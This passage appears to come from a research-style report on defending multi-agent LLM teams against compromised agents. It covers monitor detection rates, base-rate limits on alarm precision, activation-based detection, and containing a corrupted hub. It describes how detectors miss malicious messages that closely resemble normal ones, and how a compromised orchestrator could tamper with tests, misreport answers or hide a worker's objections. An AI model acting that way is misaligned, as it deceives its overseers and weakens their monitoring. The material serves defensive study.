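| G-Safeguard | 79.5% | 17.4% |
| XG-Guard | 80.1% | 16.5% |
| SAIGuard | 89.8% | 5.4% |

Asking the sender for a new message works if someone altered the original in transit, but a compromised sender may reply with one that is just as bad.

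SAIGuard reacts to messages that differ enough from normal. It flagged too many harmless messages when the threshold was strict and missed attacks when it was loose. On one set of attacks, SAIGuard caught 99% of malicious messages at its standard setting, and 98% of its alarms were correct.

That second figure would be much lower in a system where attacks are rare. If a share $p$ of messages is malicious, and a monitor catches a share $d$ of those and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the honest ones, then

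$$\text{share of alarms that are correct}=\frac{pd}{pd+(1-p)f}$$

Suppose the monitor catches 99% of malicious messages and flags 1% of honest ones. If three in eight messages are malicious, 98% of its alarms are correct. If one in 1,000 is malicious, only 9% are correct, and an operator who silenced an agent at every alarm would usually silence an honest one. A test with many attackers is therefore a poor guide to how disruptive a monitor would be in ordinary use.

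Many of these systems work from message embeddings. *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail* (Zhang, Zheng and Chen, 2026) showed that such detectors can miss malicious messages that closely resemble normal ones. The paper suggests also using the sending model's confidence in its word choices, which improved robustness. However, both signals weakened over successive rounds as honest agents repeated the attacker's claims. This happened faster in dense networks, which gives the defender less time to act. *OpenEvoShield* (2026) adds that most defences assume a fixed setting, although both attacks and the normal behaviour of honest agents change.

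### Looking inside the model

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, examined an agent's internal activations, the numbers a model computes while producing its text. Their system, AcMAS, records the activations of agents doing normal work and averages them into a reference pattern $\mu$. It then measures how far an agent's current activations $h$ point away from that pattern:

$$\delta=1-\cos(h,\mu)$$

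If $\delta$ is too large, AcMAS shifts the activations part of the way back towards normal and leaves the agent in the team.

AcMAS had its biggest advantage over detectors that rely on the message graph in teams whose agents act when they have work to do, instead of in fixed rounds. In these teams, its detection score (F1) was 0.93, compared with 0.38 for the other detectors. In teams with fixed rounds, the scores were 0.94 and 0.72. Many orchestrated teams, including the team of four, work without fixed rounds. Agents completed 97% of their tasks with AcMAS and 83% with defences that isolate suspects.

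AcMAS needs access to the model's internals, and the tests used open-source models. A company that rents a closed model over the internet usually can't read or change its activations, so only the model's developer could offer this protection.

### Why a corrupted hub is hard to contain

Most of these defences work by shifting attention from a suspected agent to others. The Friedkin-Johnsen formulas predicted that this would not weaken an attacker at the hub of a star network.

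The trust experiments had better results than that. With Qwen3-235B, fixed scores cut the average attack success rate to 0.03. If the three positions count equally, the rate at the hub can't have been much above 0.1. The mathematical model divides a fixed amount of attention among an agent's neighbours, but a language model that sees a very low score next to its only incoming message can fall back on its own answer. The agents could do this because they all saw the same multiple-choice question. The coder in the team of four gets its task from the orchestrator, so it would have nothing to build if it stopped trusting the orchestrator.

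A corrupted hub also controls much of the evidence against it, since it can leave a worker's objection out of its summaries. A monitor, like the independent reviewer described earlier, so needs information that doesn't pass through the hub, such as copies of every message taken directly from the software that carries them.

In some designs, the hub would do the scoring itself. Ebrahimi and colleagues assume they can trust the coordinator, which receives the credibility scores and writes the final answer. An attacker who controls the coordinator can ignore the scores, so they offer no protection. An orchestrator that passes test questions to its workers could also change the questions or misreport the answers. The owner can prevent this tampering by sending tests straight to each agent and storing the scores where no agent can edit them.

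Even when an alarm is correct, the operator faces a difficult choice about whether to remove the agent. Removing a leaf from a star of six agents leaves five that can still work together, while removing the hub leaves five that can't reach one another. Shi and colleagues warn that isolation does more damage when the suspect has a central role, and this applies equally to false alarms.

Replacing or repairing the hub would keep the team connected. INFA-Guard fills the attacker's place in the network with a copy of another agent, including its model, role, memory and tools. This suits teams of interchangeable agents, but in the team of four it would put a second coder or reviewer where the orchestrator had been. A company could instead keep a spare orchestrator with clean instructions and have it restart the task from the user's original request, rather than from the old orchestrator's notes,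 which may contain the attacker's claims.

### Resisting lies without rejecting corrections

A defence that makes agents harder to mislead can also make them harder to correct. Suppose a leaf has a peer pull of 0.2 and its hub's answer never changes. If the leaf starts out certain of the right answer and the hub lies, the leaf still gives the right answer a probability of 0.8. It gives a wrong answer the same probability if it starts out certain of that answer and an honest hub tries to correct it.

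Whether resistance is worthwhile depends on how reliable the sender is. Suppose a worker is right 80% of the time by itself, an honest orchestrator is always right, and a compromised one always lies. A worker that always follows the orchestrator will then be right more often than one working alone if the orchestrator is honest more than 80% of the time. Few owners expect their orchestrator to be compromised 20% of the time, so an obedient worker looks best on average accuracy. But an attacker can save its lies for the decisions where errors do the most harm. It may therefore make sense for workers to follow the orchestrator on routine matters but require independent evidence before paying an invoice or deleting files.

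Abedini and colleagues also warn that stubbornness gives an agent more influence whether or not it is competent, so a stubborn honest agent with poor judgement can pull the whole team towards its mistakes. In their experiments, making honest agents more persuasive reduced attack success more consistently than the other changes to their behaviour, and making them both persuasive and stubborn generally worked best. Persuasive agents can help spread corrections as well as resist lies, but they also spread their own mistakes more effectively.

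Trust scores are meant to avoid this trade-off by making agents resist some senders and not others. They work only as well as an agent's past behaviour predicts its next message. A low score can suppress a correction from an agent that is usually wrong, and filtering by confidence can suppress an honest agent that has noticed a problem but isn't sure. One option is to let a low-scoring agent request a check but not change the answer itself. If the reviewer in the team of four has a poor record but objects to a script, the company could run the script in a test folder before deciding whether to deliver it.
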